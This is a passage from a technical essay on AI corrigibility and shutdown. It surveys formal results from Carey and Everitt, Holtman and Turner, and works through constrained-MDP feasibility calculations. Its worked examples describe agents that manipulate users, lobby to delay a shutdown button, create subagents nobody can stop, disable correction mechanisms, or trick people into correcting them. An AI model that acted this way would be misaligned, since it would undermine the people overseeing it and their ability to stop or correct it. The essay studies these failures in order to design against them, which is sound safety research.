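A policy with all three properties is "shutdown instructable", or "weakly shutdown instructable" if it has only the weaker form of obedience. Carey and Everitt prove that every shutdown-instructable policy is beneficial. Their proof starts with the set A of all observations after which stopping would be better for the human than letting the agent continue.

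1. After an observation a in A, a vigilant human asks for shutdown and an obedient agent shuts down. The human gets exactly what shutdown gives, so E[U | a] = E[U_{S=0} | a].
2. After any other observation, continuing is at least as good as stopping, or the observation would have been in A. So E[U | a] ≥ E[U_{S=0} | a].
3. Multiply each line by the probability of its observation and add them up. The result is E[U] ≥ E[U_{S=0}]. The probabilities are the same on both sides because the human's observations come before shutdown, so forcing a shutdown doesn't change them.
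4. By caution, E[U_{S=0}] ≥ 0. Therefore E[U] ≥ 0.

The agent's objective doesn't appear in any of the four steps, so the result holds however wrong that objective is. The first step uses only requests that a vigilant human actually makes, so weak obedience would be enough here.

A similar calculation applies when shutdown is not guaranteed. Let ε be the probability that the agent keeps running after an observation in A, either because the human doesn't ask it to shut down or because it doesn't obey. If no such failure leaves the human more than L worse off than shutdown would, then E[U] ≥ −εL. For example, if ε = 0.001 and L = 100, the human's expected utility is at least −0.1.

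### When people change their minds

Strong obedience matters when people's wishes change. Alexander Turner suggested testing control by asking whether the agent would get in people's way if they wanted something else, and called this property non-obstruction. In the formal version, a change is a new utility function for the human and a new way of giving instructions. For example, a user tires of the chatbot and starts asking it to stop. A policy is non-obstructive under a set of changes if, after each one, the human's expected utility is at least as high as under shutdown: E[U] ≥ E[U_{S=0}].

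Carey and Everitt consider only changes that preserve vigilance, meaning that a human who was vigilant in a situation before the change is still vigilant in it afterwards. Their Theorem 14 states that a policy is obedient and ensures vigilance if and only if it is non-obstructive under every such change.

One half of the theorem follows from the proof above. After the change, the human is still vigilant and the agent is still obedient. Obedience is preserved because do(H = 0) sets the instruction directly, so the result doesn't depend on how the human would have chosen it. Steps 1 to 3 then give E[U] ≥ E[U_{S=0}]. Weak obedience would not be enough, since the changed human may ask for shutdown in a situation where the human didn't ask before.

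The other half works by constructing a user whom the policy harms. Suppose the chatbot has a one-in-a-million chance of ignoring a stop request in a certain situation, and a user who makes that request there would lose 100 million units of utility if refused. The expected loss is 100, and a larger loss from refusal can outweigh whatever good the chatbot does elsewhere. The same construction works for lapses in vigilance. The theorem needs probability 1 because it covers every possible utility function, including those with losses of any size. Similarly, no fixed penalty was enough for an objective without an upper limit. If the designer can limit the losses, the −εL calculation applies and a high probability may be enough.

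Caution does not appear in the theorem. The chatbot that holds the user's passwords is non-obstructive under the user's present wishes, because the user is better off keeping it than losing it, but the user is still worse off than neutral.

The fourth policy in the table shows why an agent that already knows what people want might still obstruct them. This policy manipulates the user into giving a reversed instruction, then does the opposite. It therefore shuts down for exactly those users who would be better off if it did. This makes it shutdown-aligned in Carey and Everitt's formal sense, which means that the agent shuts down with certainty whenever the human's information makes stopping the better option, whether or not anyone asks. A policy that is both shutdown-aligned and cautious is beneficial by the same proof, except that the conclusion of step 1 is now true by definition. Such a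 policy also works when nobody is watching, whereas shutdown instructability needs constant supervision.

Now suppose the user only wants the chatbot to do as it is told. Continuing with permission is worth 1, continuing against a stop request is worth −1, and stopping is worth 0. The manipulating chatbot has led half its users to say "stop", and it continues anyway, which is worth −1 each. It stops for the other half, which is worth 0. The average is −1/2, which is worse than shutdown. (The published figure is −1, which is also worse than shutdown.) The chatbot that obeys and does not manipulate users still averages 1/2.

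If a shutdown-aligned agent misreads what people value, they can't correct the mistake by telling it to stop. This gives a designer who suspects that the objective is wrong a strong reason to prefer instructability.

The two properties coincide when the agent can't work out people's wishes on its own. A shutdown-aligned agent must then leave the human vigilant and follow the human's shutdown requests, provided that it is cautious, it doesn't shut down indiscriminately, and its decision determines whether shutdown happens. The required uncertainty is quite demanding, because the agent must consider it possible that shutdown really is better whenever the human has asked for it or has lapsed in vigilance.

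### Optimising within the three constraints

Carey and Everitt turn the definition into an algorithm. Let C be 0 if the human is vigilant and 1 otherwise, and let R be any objective the designer supplies. The algorithm returns a policy that will

maximise E^π[R]

subject to P^π(C = 0) = 1, P^π(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1 and E^π[U_{S=0}] ≥ 0

Let R be 1 if the chatbot continues the conversation and 0 if it stops. Without constraints, the best policy always continues and scores 1. Three policies satisfy the constraints. In the first, the chatbot doesn't manipulate the user and obeys, which scores 1/2. The other two always stop, one with manipulation and one without, and both score 0. (The one with manipulation passes the vigilance test for the same reason as the agent that always shuts down.) The algorithm picks the obedient policy.

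Then suppose a bug adds 100 points for manipulating the user. The algorithm now picks manipulation followed by shutdown, for a score of 100. This chatbot is useless and the user may well resent it, but the average utility is 0, which satisfies the guarantee. Without the vigilance constraint, the algorithm would have chosen to manipulate and obey, for a score of 100.5 and an average utility of −1/2.

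This guarantee, Proposition 19, holds only if some policy satisfies all three constraints, and there may be none. If the stop link works only 99% of the time, no policy can obey with probability 1. If users already depended on the chatbot before its first decision, shutdown may do net harm whatever the chatbot decides. In *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, Koen Holtman imagines an "Unstoppable Weasel" that chews the wiring in an agent's core until the reward function is scrambled. No action by the agent can prevent this, so no design is corrigible in a universe that contains the weasel.

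The algorithm also takes as inputs the probability of vigilance and the probability of shutdown under every policy, so whoever runs it must first know how people would respond to everything the agent might do.

### Taking away the reason to influence the instruction

Utility indifference doesn't need a model of vigilance, because its compensation leaves the agent with nothing to gain by changing the instruction. The agent maximises E[R | H = 1] in its first decision, as if permission to continue were certain.

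If the chatbot is permitted to continue, it gets a full conversation whether or not it has manipulated anyone. It is therefore indifferent between manipulating and not, so a tiny side benefit can decide which it does. If the reward function gives a small bonus for emotional language, and emotional language confuses users about whether to leave, the chatbot uses it. It then obeys the instruction it receives, and the average utility is −1/2. Carey and Everitt give a similar counterexample, which also defeats causal indifference. Causal indifference fixes the method's failure over subagents but not its failure over vigilance.

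They can prove that utility indifference gives weak shutdown instructability, but only under conditions that assume most of the answer:

- an agent that acts as if permission were certain leaves the human vigilant;
- whatever such an agent does first, it can still obey afterwards;
- both instructions have a positive probability under every policy;
- every policy is cautious.

The second condition fails as soon as the agent's preferred first decision creates a subagent that nobody can stop.

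Holtman's version of utility indifference is meant to address this. Holtman tested it in a simulated car factory with a button for ending petrol car production. A petrol car earns the agent 2 before people press the button and −2 afterwards, while an electric car always earns 1. People will press the button after six time steps unless the agent lobbies them. In each step it spends lobbying, the agent makes nine cars instead of ten. Without compensation, the agent lobbies for a later press. Holtman's method compensates the agent when people press the button, with a reward equal to the value it would have expected if production had gone on as before, minus the value it expects under the new rewards. In the simulations, the compensated agent never lobbied, at any of five levels of lobbying power, and it switched to electric cars when people pressed the button.

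The agent can predict exactly when the button will be pressed, but it invests as if that will never happen. In one run, it halted production just before the press to improve a petrol line that it would never use again. The compensation also doesn't remove reasons to disable the button that come from the task itself. If disabling the button happened to raise output by 1% for that step, disabling it became one of the agent's preferred actions.

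Holtman then let the agent build a second petrol line run by a subagent, choosing between a stoppable and an unstoppable version at the same price. The compensated agent was indifferent between them. When the compensation was cut to 90%, the agent chose the stoppable line but also started lobbying again. A better fix was a penalty of 10,000 at each step where an agent working under the post-press rewards could no longer reach a set minimum. An unstoppable petrol line would lose 20 points at every step after the press, so the agent avoided building one.

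The repair fails for a subagent that builds only petrol engines. The post-press rewards count finished cars, so they don't fall if the engine line never stops. Holtman suggests stronger penalties and a market in which stoppable components are cheaper, but the proof of corrigibility relies on the expectation that advanced agents will usually want to keep control of their subagents in case they need them for something else later. This seems plausible in many cases, but it is still an assumption, and the claim to satisfy all five conditions of Soares and colleagues depends on it. The incentive to keep control may disappear where the drawbacks of a stop function outweigh the value of being able to reuse the subagent.

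Carey and Everitt's obedience condition covers the engine line, since S = 0 requires every subagent to have shut down, but someone has to define "subagent". Holtman asks what should happen at shutdown to a hobby club that the agent founded and subsidises, where people build petrol engines for fun. The agent can withdraw the subsidy, but it is much less clear that the agent should disband the club or stop the members from starting another one with their own money.

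### The human's true utility

Carey and Everitt themselves raise the most serious objection to the three constraints. Vigilance and caution both contain U, the human's true utility. If designers knew U, they could build an agent that maximises it, and would have much less use for a stop instruction. Corrigibility is meant to help when the utility function is wrong, so an algorithm that needs the right one as an input isn't a satisfactory solution.

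In the chatbot example, a wrong U can stop two of the three constraints from excluding any policy. Suppose the designers believe that longer conversations are better for people, and use conversation time in place of U. By this measure, continuing always scores 1 and stopping always scores 0. Stopping is never better, so every user counts as vigilant. Shutdown scores 0, so every policy counts as cautious. The policy of manipulating users and obeying them now passes all three tests. It also has the same average conversation time as the honest policy, so the algorithm doesn't favor the honest one. Only obedience still excludes some policies, because its formula doesn't contain U.

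The objection is a little less damaging than it looks, because the constraints don't require knowing all of U. Vigilance requires knowing only whether stopping is better than continuing, and caution requires knowing only the sign of an average. Errors in one direction also leave the guarantee intact. If designers put too many observations in the set A, and ensure that people ask for shutdown after all of them, people will still ask whenever they need to. If designers underestimate how well shutdown leaves people, they impose a stricter form of caution than necessary. Either error may reduce the useful work the AI does, or even leave no policy that qualifies, but neither lets a harmful policy through. However, the estimates must err in the safe direction for every policy the optimiser considers, including those the designers never imagined.

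Carey and Everitt list several methods that might approximately meet the two conditions without full knowledge of U. To support vigilance, designers could have AI advisers debate a plan's merits in front of the human, or train the agent to explain the consequences of its plans. Indifference methods could reduce the agent's incentive to lie, and interpretability tools, which examine a system's internal workings, could help detect lies. These methods make vigilance more likely but don't guarantee it, because a user can receive an accurate account of the chatbot's plans and not read it.

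For caution, they suggest attainable utility preservation and "future task" regularisers, which favour actions with small or reversible effects. These apply fairly directly to the problem of indispensability, since moving someone's whole life into a chatbot is hard to reverse. They help less with a user in the middle of an emergency, who may suffer from a shutdown even though the chatbot has changed very little.

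They expect some of these methods to fall short, because the theorem requires vigilance with probability 1, and they leave the question of when an approximation is close enough to future work. A company could roughly estimate how close a method comes by asking users, a week after their conversations, whether they should have stopped sooner. If 3,000 randomly chosen users all said no, the rate of regretted conversations would be below about 0.1%, with 95% confidence. That figure would apply only to people and conversations like those in the trial. It would also depend on the users' later judgement, which the chatbot might have influenced if it could influence their instructions.

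## Checking that a compliant policy exists and calculating its cost

Carey and Everitt's algorithm protects people only if at least one policy satisfies its constraints. In a small environment, a designer can calculate before the agent acts whether such a policy exists. The same calculation shows how much of the ordinary objective the agent has to give up.

### Constrained Markov decision processes

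A constrained Markov decision process has several reward functions. The agent maximises one of them, and its policy must reach a set minimum on each of the others. Altman (1999), in *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, gives the standard theory. Szepesvári (2020), in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, gives everyday cases, such as the software of a self-driving car, which has to balance safety, efficiency and comfort, and states the problem as

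maximise V^π(r₀), subject to V^π(rᵢ) ≥ θᵢ for i = 1, …, n

Here V^π(r) is the expected discounted total of reward r under policy π, and θᵢ is the minimum for the i-th constraint. For shutdown, r₀ is the ordinary objective and one constraint may be enough. That constraint's reward, r₁, is the probability that a stop instruction would succeed.

The feasibility problem is to find out whether any policy reaches all the minimums. It does not involve r₀, so a designer can solve it before anyone has written the ordinary objective.

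### Testing feasibility with a linear program

A linear program maximises a weighted sum of unknown quantities, subject to conditions that are also weighted sums. In the warehouse, the unknowns are the probabilities of idling, maintaining the link, delegating and neglecting the link. With a threshold of 0.95, the program is

maximise 6x_M + 9x_D + 10x_N

subject to x_I + 0.99x_M + 0.60x_D + 0.10x_N ≥ 0.95

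where the four probabilities are at least 0 and add up to 1. To test feasibility, the designer ignores the scores and maximises the left side of the condition. The maximum is 1.00, from idling, so a compliant policy exists. If the maximum were 0.94, no policy would comply, however cleverly it mixed its actions. Szepesvári points out that this works for any problem with a single constraint. The designer treats the constrained reward as the only reward, solves an ordinary Markov decision process, and compares the result with the threshold.

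When the agent makes a series of decisions, the unknowns are "occupancy measures", which give the discounted share of time that the agent spends in each state taking each action. If the warehouse runs for many shifts with a discount factor of 0.9, the first shift has a weight of 0.1, the second 0.09, and so on. If each shift has a 10% chance of a stop instruction, these weights are also the probabilities that the first instruction arrives on each shift.

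To keep the program short, let the agent choose only between maintaining and delegating. Delegating even once leaves a 10% chance that nobody can ever recall one of the outside processes, so every later shutdown probability falls by a tenth. (Further delegation doesn't add to this lasting risk.) Let m and d be the shares of maintenance and delegation up to and including the first delegation, and m′ and d′ the shares afterwards. The program is

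maximise 6m + 9d + 6m′ + 9d′

subject to

m + d = 0.1 + 0.9m

m′ + d′ = 0.9(d + m′ + d′)

0.99m + 0.60d + 0.891m′ + 0.54d′ ≥ 0.95

The two equations track how the agent moves between states. An agent that hasn't yet delegated is either on its first shift or has just finished a maintenance shift. An agent that has already delegated reached that state from its first delegation or from a later shift. *Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Data Coverage* (2025) gives the general program, which has one such equation for each state and one inequality for each constraint.

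Maintaining the link on every shift gives 0.99, so this problem is feasible too. But if the agent delegated yesterday, before the analysis began, maintenance gives only 0.891. Restoring the option to idle raises the maximum only to 0.90, so no policy can reach 0.95.

Linear programs of this kind allow the agent to choose at random, which a company may not want. Szepesvári notes that random choices are hard to explain and make it hard to hold anyone accountable, and Carey and Everitt's model uses only deterministic decision rules. Without randomisation, checking feasibility can become much harder. Eugene Feinberg proved that it is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast for every large problem.

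The proof turns the Hamiltonian cycle problem, which is to decide whether a network has a route that visits every point exactly once and returns to its start, into a feasibility check. For example, suppose a robot inspects four stop switches connected by one-way corridors, starting at the first. It earns 1 each time it leaves the first switch, and the discount factor is 1/2. If it returns to the first switch every four steps, its total is 1 + 1/16 + 1/256 + …, or 16/15. If it returns every three steps, its total is 8/7. Two constraints can set 16/15 as both the minimum and the maximum total. Any deterministic policy that satisfies both must visit every switch exactly once per round. A fast feasibility check would therefore give a fast method for deciding whether any network has such a route, and no fast method is known.

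This result concerns the worst case. The warehouse agent has only four actions, so the manager can check them by hand. The result would matter for a system with thousands of states and several constraints. In such a system, failing to find a compliant deterministic policy is weak evidence that none exists.

### What the constraint costs

The cost of the constraint is the best score without it minus the best score with it. If the threshold applies to every action separately, the warehouse agent's costs are:

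| Threshold | Best action left | Score | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.10 | Neglect | 10 | 0 |
| Above 0.10, up to 0.60 | Delegate | 9 | 1 |
| Above 0.60, up to 0.99 | Maintain | 6 | 4 |
| Above 0.99 | Idle | 0 | 10 |

A constraint does not lower the best achievable score on the objective if a policy that is optimal without the constraint already satisfies it. In this warehouse, that happens only at thresholds too low to be useful. If a new stop link needed no maintenance, however, an agent that neglected it could still be stopped 99% of the time, so a threshold of 0.95 would not lower the score. The constraint would still be worth having, because a bug might later give delegation a score of 900. The constraint would then lower the best achievable score by 890 points, and it would be the only thing keeping the agent from delegating.

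Those 890 points may have no value to people, or negative value. With the original link and the bug that scores delegation at 90, the threshold of 0.95 lowers the score on the buggy objective by 84 points. If maintenance is truly worth 6 and delegation is truly worth −20 because it sends customers the wrong goods, the constraint leaves people 26 points better off. If delegation is truly worth 9 instead, the constraint leaves them 3 points worse off.

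A designer who doesn't know whether the objective is right can still estimate when the constraint is worthwhile. Suppose that there is a probability h that the work on a given shift turns out to be harmful, and that the manager then tries to stop it. A successful shutdown limits the harm to 0, and a failed one costs people 50. On other shifts the original scores are correct. The expected values to people are then:

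- Maintain: 6(1 − h) − 0.01 × 50h
- Neglect: 10(1 − h) − 0.90 × 50h

The agent maintains the link only when the constraint applies. People are better off with the constraint if h is above about 8%. If h is 1%, the constraint leaves them about 3.5 points worse off per shift. But if a failed shutdown loses them 5,000 points instead of 50, the constraint is worthwhile whenever h is above about 0.09%. So a small chance of a very bad objective can justify a shutdown requirement that loses points otherwise.

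### The price of a stricter threshold

If the agent may randomise and only its average has to reach 0.95, the linear program's solution is to delegate about 10.3% of the time and maintain the link otherwise. This policy scores about 6.31, so the constraint lowers the score by 3.69, compared with 4 when the agent maintains the link every time.

Raising the threshold from 0.95 to 0.96 would lower this score by about 0.077. This rate, about 7.7 points per unit of probability, is the constraint's Lagrange multiplier, usually written λ. The only switch that matters at this threshold is from delegation to maintenance, which lowers the score by 3 points and raises the shutdown probability by 0.39, and 3 ÷ 0.39 is about 7.7.

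The multiplier also gives a way to check that 6.31 is the best possible score. Add λ(p − 0.95) to each action's score, where p is its shutdown probability. At λ = 3 ÷ 0.39, the totals are about:

- Idle: 0.38
- Maintain: 6.31
- Delegate: 6.31
- Neglect: 3.46

No mixture of the four can have a total above 6.31. If a mixture meets the threshold, its average p is at least 0.95, so the added term is never negative and its score is at most its total. Therefore no compliant mixture scores above 6.31.

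Raising the threshold loses no points below 0.10. The loss per unit of threshold is 2 points between 0.10 and 0.60, about 7.7 between 0.60 and 0.99, and 600 above 0.99. Going from 0.60 to 0.99 therefore loses 3 points, and going from 0.99 to 1 loses another 6. A manager who sees these figures would probably ask for 0.99, which loses only 0.31 points more than 0.95, and think hard before asking for 0.999.

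A Lagrange multiplier calculated once can't reliably replace the constraint as a fixed weight, because it depends on the units of the scores. Multiplying all the scores by ten leaves the best compliant mixture unchanged but raises the multiplier to about 77. With a fixed weight of 10 on the shutdown probability, the agent maintains the link under the original scores but neglects it under the new ones.

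Maximising a weighted sum of rewards can't replace the constraint, even at the weight where maintenance and delegation have equal totals. At that weight, the agent may delegate on every shift and be stoppable only 60% of the time. Szepesvári calls the mistake of treating the two methods as equivalent the "scalarization fallacy". Some deterministic policy always maximises a weighted sum of rewards, whereas the best policy under an average constraint may have to randomise. The right mixture of maintenance and delegation also maximises the sum, but so do other policies, so the agent won't necessarily choose it.

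Szepesvári uses the fallacy to question the reward hypothesis, Richard Sutton's claim that all goals can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single reward. On his account, the hypothesis looks too limiting for problems with minimums of this kind. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, by Bowling, Martin and colleagues, sets out to specify exactly what a goal must be like for the hypothesis to hold. Anyone who tries to train a stoppable system by adding a shutdown term to its reward is relying on the hypothesis, perhaps without noticing.

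Learning algorithms often adjust the weight during training, raising it when the policy violates the constraint and lowering it when the policy satisfies the constraint with a margin. Szepesvári argues that this can work if the weight changes much faster than the policy, but that in nearly all the papers using two speeds, the policy changes much faster than the weight. In a simulation with one state and two actions, this second arrangement made the policy swing between its extremes without settling. A warehouse agent trained this way might alternate between always maintaining the link and always delegating, and the company would end up with whichever behavior the agent had when training ended.

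The score lost by complying is still useful as a warning that the objective may be wrong. With delegation scored at 900, the loss at an average of 0.95 is 2,250. A designer who expected a loss near 8 has good reason to reread the objective. A large loss can also mean that shutdown really does sacrifice a lot in this warehouse, so the designer can't tell from the number alone whether the objective is wrong.

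### Averages can hide an agent that nobody can stop

An average constraint lets good cases make up for bad ones. Szepesvári gives an example with two states, left and right, in which only the first step counts and the average constrained reward must be at least 0. An agent that starts on the right earns 1 on both the main reward and the constrained reward. An agent that starts on the left can stay, which earns 0 on both, or move right, which earns 1 on the main reward and −1 on the constrained one.

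If the agent always starts on the left, it is never allowed to move. If it starts there three times in four, it can move with probability 1/3, because the 1 it earns on the right offsets the violations. The best behaviour on the left therefore depends on how often the agent starts elsewhere. Similarly, a company could have 99 warehouses that are stoppable with probability 0.99 and one that is stoppable with probability 0.10. The average would still be 0.98, but that wouldn't protect the people who work next to the last one.

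Averaging over time has a similar effect. The solution to the program for many shifts is roughly m = 0.910, d = 0.009, m′ = 0 and d′ = 0.081, with an average score of 6.27. Under this policy, an agent that has never delegated does so with a probability of about 1% on each shift, and after the first time it delegates on every shift. The policy meets the threshold of 0.95 because a stop instruction will probably arrive early, while the link is still in good order. If 300 shifts pass without an instruction, there is a 95% chance that the agent has already started delegating, and a stop instruction then succeeds with a probability of only 0.54.

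The remedy is to impose the constraint in every state the agent may reach. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls these state-wise constraints a more rigorous definition of safety. Another option is to limit the total risk along every possible history. *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* does this by adding a budget to the agent's state, so each choice must leave enough for later ones. The exact calculation can be as hard as the knapsack problem, another standard problem with no known fast solution, so the method approximates it by rounding the budget.

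Requiring a threshold on average isn't always worse than requiring it for every action. At a threshold of 0.995, the requirement for every action allows the agent only to idle. The average requirement lets it idle half the time and maintain the link the other half, for a score of 3, and the manager can still stop it with a probability of at least 0.99 on every shift. Averaging causes problems when the mixture includes unreliable actions. A designer could require at least 0.95 for every action and 0.995 on average, which would allow this mixture but exclude delegation.

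### How an agent runs out of compliant policies

A mistake in the objective can't rule out every compliant policy at the start, but an agent that acts on the mistake without a constraint may reach a state from which no policy complies. After one morning of unconstrained delegation, the warehouse's shutdown probability can be at most 0.90, so no policy can meet a constraint of 0.95 imposed that afternoon.

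Imposing the constraint from the start is not enough if it covers only the present. For example, an agent might be able to sign a contract on Monday that brings in outside processes on Wednesday. The stop link works with probability 0.99 on Monday and Tuesday, so signing passes a test that covers one shift. From Wednesday, no action keeps that probability above 0.90, so the agent has no compliant action left even though it followed the rule at every earlier step.

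Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, use an emergency-braking task to show how a system can lose its compliant options, which they call the infeasibility phenomenon. Their controller planned only five steps ahead, too few to account for all the future constraints. By the fourth step it was doing everything it could to avoid a violation, but it was too late. A long enough planning horizon removed the problem. They also trained a policy by reinforcement learning, which had the same problem after 50 training steps because it was still a poor solution to its task. Training it for 10,000 steps mostly solved this. A badly designed constraint and incomplete training can therefore each cause infeasibility, and fixing the constraint does not correct for incomplete training.

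*Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) distinguishes the "safe set", the states that satisfy the constraint now, from the "feasible set", the states from which a given policy will keep satisfying it. An agent that has signed the contract is in the safe set on Monday evening but outside the feasible set.

One way to test for this in advance is to calculate, for each state, the worst violation that the agent will have to accept even if it does everything right from then on. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) defines it as

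V*(s) = min over policies π of max over times t of h(s_t)

where h is positive when the agent violates the constraint. A state is feasible if V* is at most 0. In the warehouse, let h be 0.95 minus the probability of a successful shutdown on that shift. Before the agent signs, it could idle forever, so V* is 0.95 − 1.00 = −0.05. After it signs, the best it can do is 0.90, so V* is +0.05. The constraint should therefore remove any action that leads to a state with a positive V*, which rules out signing on Monday, while the manager can still stop everything. The same paper adds a rule for agents that are already in an infeasible state, which is to stop pursuing the return and make future violations as small as possible.

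Some rule of this kind is necessary, because an optimiser with no permitted actions still has to do something. In the warehouse with the lasting 10% risk, idling now has a shutdown probability of 0.90, maintenance 0.891, delegation 0.54 and neglect 0.09. Four possible fallback rules give these results:

| Rule when no action reaches 0.95 | Choice | Choice if a bug scores delegation at 900 |
|---|---|---|
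| Ignore the constraint | Neglect (0.09) | Delegate (0.54) |
| Make the violation as small as possible | Idle (0.90) | Idle (0.90) |
| Stay within 0.01 of the best available | Maintain (0.891) | Maintain (0.891) |
| Use a weight of 20 on shutdown | Maintain (0.891) | Delegate (0.54) |

Ignoring the constraint is the worst rule, though a careless programmer could easily end up with it by letting the optimiser carry on after the first step fails. It can also do damage when nothing is really wrong. *Infeasible optimization problems and the hierarchical augmented Lagrangian method in imitation learning* (2026) discusses a method whose feasibility depends critically on the chosen bound and on estimates that keep changing during training. Suppose the warehouse agent can't idle, and its estimate for maintenance drifts from 0.951 to 0.949. No policy then meets a threshold of 0.95, so an agent that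 ignores the constraint in such cases would neglect the link altogether because of an error of 0.002.

Making the violation as small as possible avoids this, but it gives up 6 points of useful work to raise the shutdown probability by 0.009. The third rule seems better for the warehouse, as long as the designer sets the tolerance in advance. Unlike the weight of 20, it also prevents the objective from affecting which actions count as safe enough.

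The agent could also switch itself off immediately and call the manager. This has a 90% chance of stopping everything. In the other 10% of cases, an outside process keeps running, and the agent can no longer help deal with it. Whether switching off is better than idling depends on whether the agent knows something useful about the process and whether anyone answers the call.

An agent that learns by trial and error may also break the constraint while learning to satisfy it. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) assumes that a strictly safe policy exists, meaning one that satisfies the constraint with some margin, but points out that this doesn't make learning safe if the learner doesn't know the policy. In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the learner starts with a known set of safe policies, which keep the safety constraint feasible throughout training with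 high probability.

In the shutdown problem, designers usually know one compliant policy from the start, which is to switch off immediately. This helps only as long as switching off works. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) studies the harder case in which nobody can end a run early, so a learner can't avoid a violation by stopping just before it. A warehouse agent that has delegated work to outside processes is close to this case, because it may recognise the next dangerous step and still be unable to halt those processes.

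### When even perfect correction comes too late

A stop instruction that always works can still arrive after the damage. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, measures how much correction can help in the worst case. The measure is proportional regret, the share of the achievable value that a policy loses:

(best value − value achieved) ÷ (best value − worst value)

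It is 0 for the best policy and 1 for the worst, and changing the units of the reward doesn't affect it.

If the true reward function might be either R or its exact opposite, and the agent never learns anything about which it is, no policy can guarantee a proportional regret below 1/2. A policy that loses a share q of the value under R loses 1 − q under the opposite function, so at least one of the two losses is 1/2 or more.

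Turner then allows for correction by assuming "perfect corrigibility", which means that the supervisor can replace the agent's policy with any other, including the best one for the true reward function. Turner calls this definition optimistic, since a real agent might resist correction or move out of the supervisor's reach. But even perfect corrigibility doesn't help in some environments. In Turner's example, the agent has to make an irreversible choice at the start. For each option, some possible reward function makes it the worst choice, so the worst-case proportional regret is 1 even if the supervisor steps in right after the first move.

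Suppose the warehouse agent's first action is to send the only stock of a medicine to one of two hospitals, and it can't get the stock back. If the other hospital needed it, replacing the agent's policy a minute later makes no difference. Tossing a coin would reduce the worst-case expected regret to 1/2, but an agent with no supervisor could do the same.

The result is quite different if the agent can undo what it has done. Let the supervisor correct the agent after t steps, and let the agent be certain of getting back to its starting state within k further steps. Turner proves that the worst-case proportional regret is then at most

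1 − γ^(t+k)

where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.99, correction after 10 steps and a return in 5, the limit is about 14%. With γ = 0.9 it is about 79%, because most of the value lies in the early steps that the agent has wasted. If every state can be reached from every other and the future isn't discounted at all, the regret is 0, since any finite period of mistakes makes no difference to the long-run average.

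The hospital case shows why someone writing a shutdown requirement should ask separately whether a compliant policy exists and whether it limits harm. An agent that sends the medicine to the wrong hospital and then shuts down on request has followed a compliant policy, and solving a linear program would correctly show that such a policy exists. Carey and Everitt's caution condition would exclude the policy if the misdelivery left people worse off than neutral on average, but only a designer who knows that the medicine matters could apply the condition.

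## Checking whether an objective allows shutdown without a constraint

A designer would not need a shutdown constraint if an agent that only maximised its objective would allow shutdown. Nayebi proves that no procedure can tell, for every possible agent, whether it will ever violate corrigibility. In a very small environment, though, a designer can list every outcome and see which objectives lead to compliance.

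### One correction and three places

Alexander Turner analysed an environment with three places, A, B and C. The agent starts at B, has ten time steps, and gets a reward that depends only on how the episode ends. On its first move it can go left, go right, stay where it is, or disable the correction mechanism. If it disables the mechanism, it keeps its policy and has time to reach any of the three places. Otherwise, people replace its policy with one that goes to A, regardless of its preferences. If A is an off state, this correction is a shutdown.

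Turner calls the agent weakly corrigible to the correction if at least one of its optimal policies leaves the mechanism alone, and strictly corrigible if none of them disables it. A weakly corrigible agent may therefore still disable the mechanism if doing so scores exactly as well as leaving it alone.

Suppose the reward can depend on whether people corrected the agent. The episode can then end in four ways: at A after a correction, or at A, B or C without one. Allowing the correction is strictly optimal only if the corrected ending has a higher reward than any of the other three. The reward values 1, 2, 3 and 4 can be assigned to the four endings in 24 orders, and the corrected ending gets the 4 in six of them, or 1/4. If the highest value appears twice, no order makes the corrected ending the sole best. So for any reward function, allowing the correction is strictly optimal for at most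 1/4 of the permutations of its reward values.

Suppose the reward depends only on the place. A is then the sole best place in at most 1/3 of the permutations. Even when A is the best place, the agent can disable the mechanism and walk to A for the same reward as allowing correction, so it is only weakly corrigible by the definitions above. No reward function of this kind makes an agent strictly corrigible. Turner describes allowing correction as strictly optimal for at most 1/3 of the permutations, but goes on to say that the agent is only weakly corrigible.

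With n places and enough time to reach them all, the limits become 1/(n + 1) and 1/n. For 99 places, they are 1 in 100 and 1 in 99.

The agents that comply are the ones people least need to correct. If an agent is strictly corrigible to A, ending at A was already its best outcome, and the correction gives it no new information.

### Accepting every correction

People rarely know in advance which correction they will want, so a useful agent should accept a correction to A, B or C. If the reward depends only on the place, accepting a correction to A requires that A be worth at least as much as B and C. The same condition applies to corrections to B and C, so all three places must be worth the same. The agent is therefore weakly corrigible to every correction only if its reward is constant, and a constant reward makes every policy optimal, including policies that do nothing useful.

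A reward that depends on the correction can do better. Suppose A, B and C are worth 10, 9 and 8 to a corrected agent and 3, 2 and 1 to an uncorrected one. Any corrected outcome is then worth more than any uncorrected one, so the agent is strictly corrigible to all three.

But suppose people are content to leave the agent alone, and it can trick them into correcting it. It gets at most 3 without a correction and at least 8 with one, so it tricks them. The same objective that makes the agent strictly corrigible in one environment gives it a motive to manipulate people in another. The agent therefore fails the third of the five conditions in *Corrigibility*, that it should have no incentive to cause its own button to be pressed.

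A designer might balance the rewards by making all three corrected endings worth 3. The agent then gains nothing by avoiding or provoking a correction, and it still prefers A when people leave it alone. But as with utility indifference, any small side benefit can then lead the agent to avoid or provoke a correction. The balance also depends on the environment. If someone locks the door to A, the best uncorrected ending is worth 2 while the corrected endings are still worth 3, so the agent again does better by getting itself corrected.

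Turner's results cover rewards for the final state, and Turner expects them to extend to rewards for the final state and action. Rewards summed over all ten steps might behave differently, because a designer could then penalise the disable action whenever it occurs. Turner regards this penalty as a patch, and a large enough error in the objective defeats it, as in the earlier example of the coffee robot's penalty for tape.

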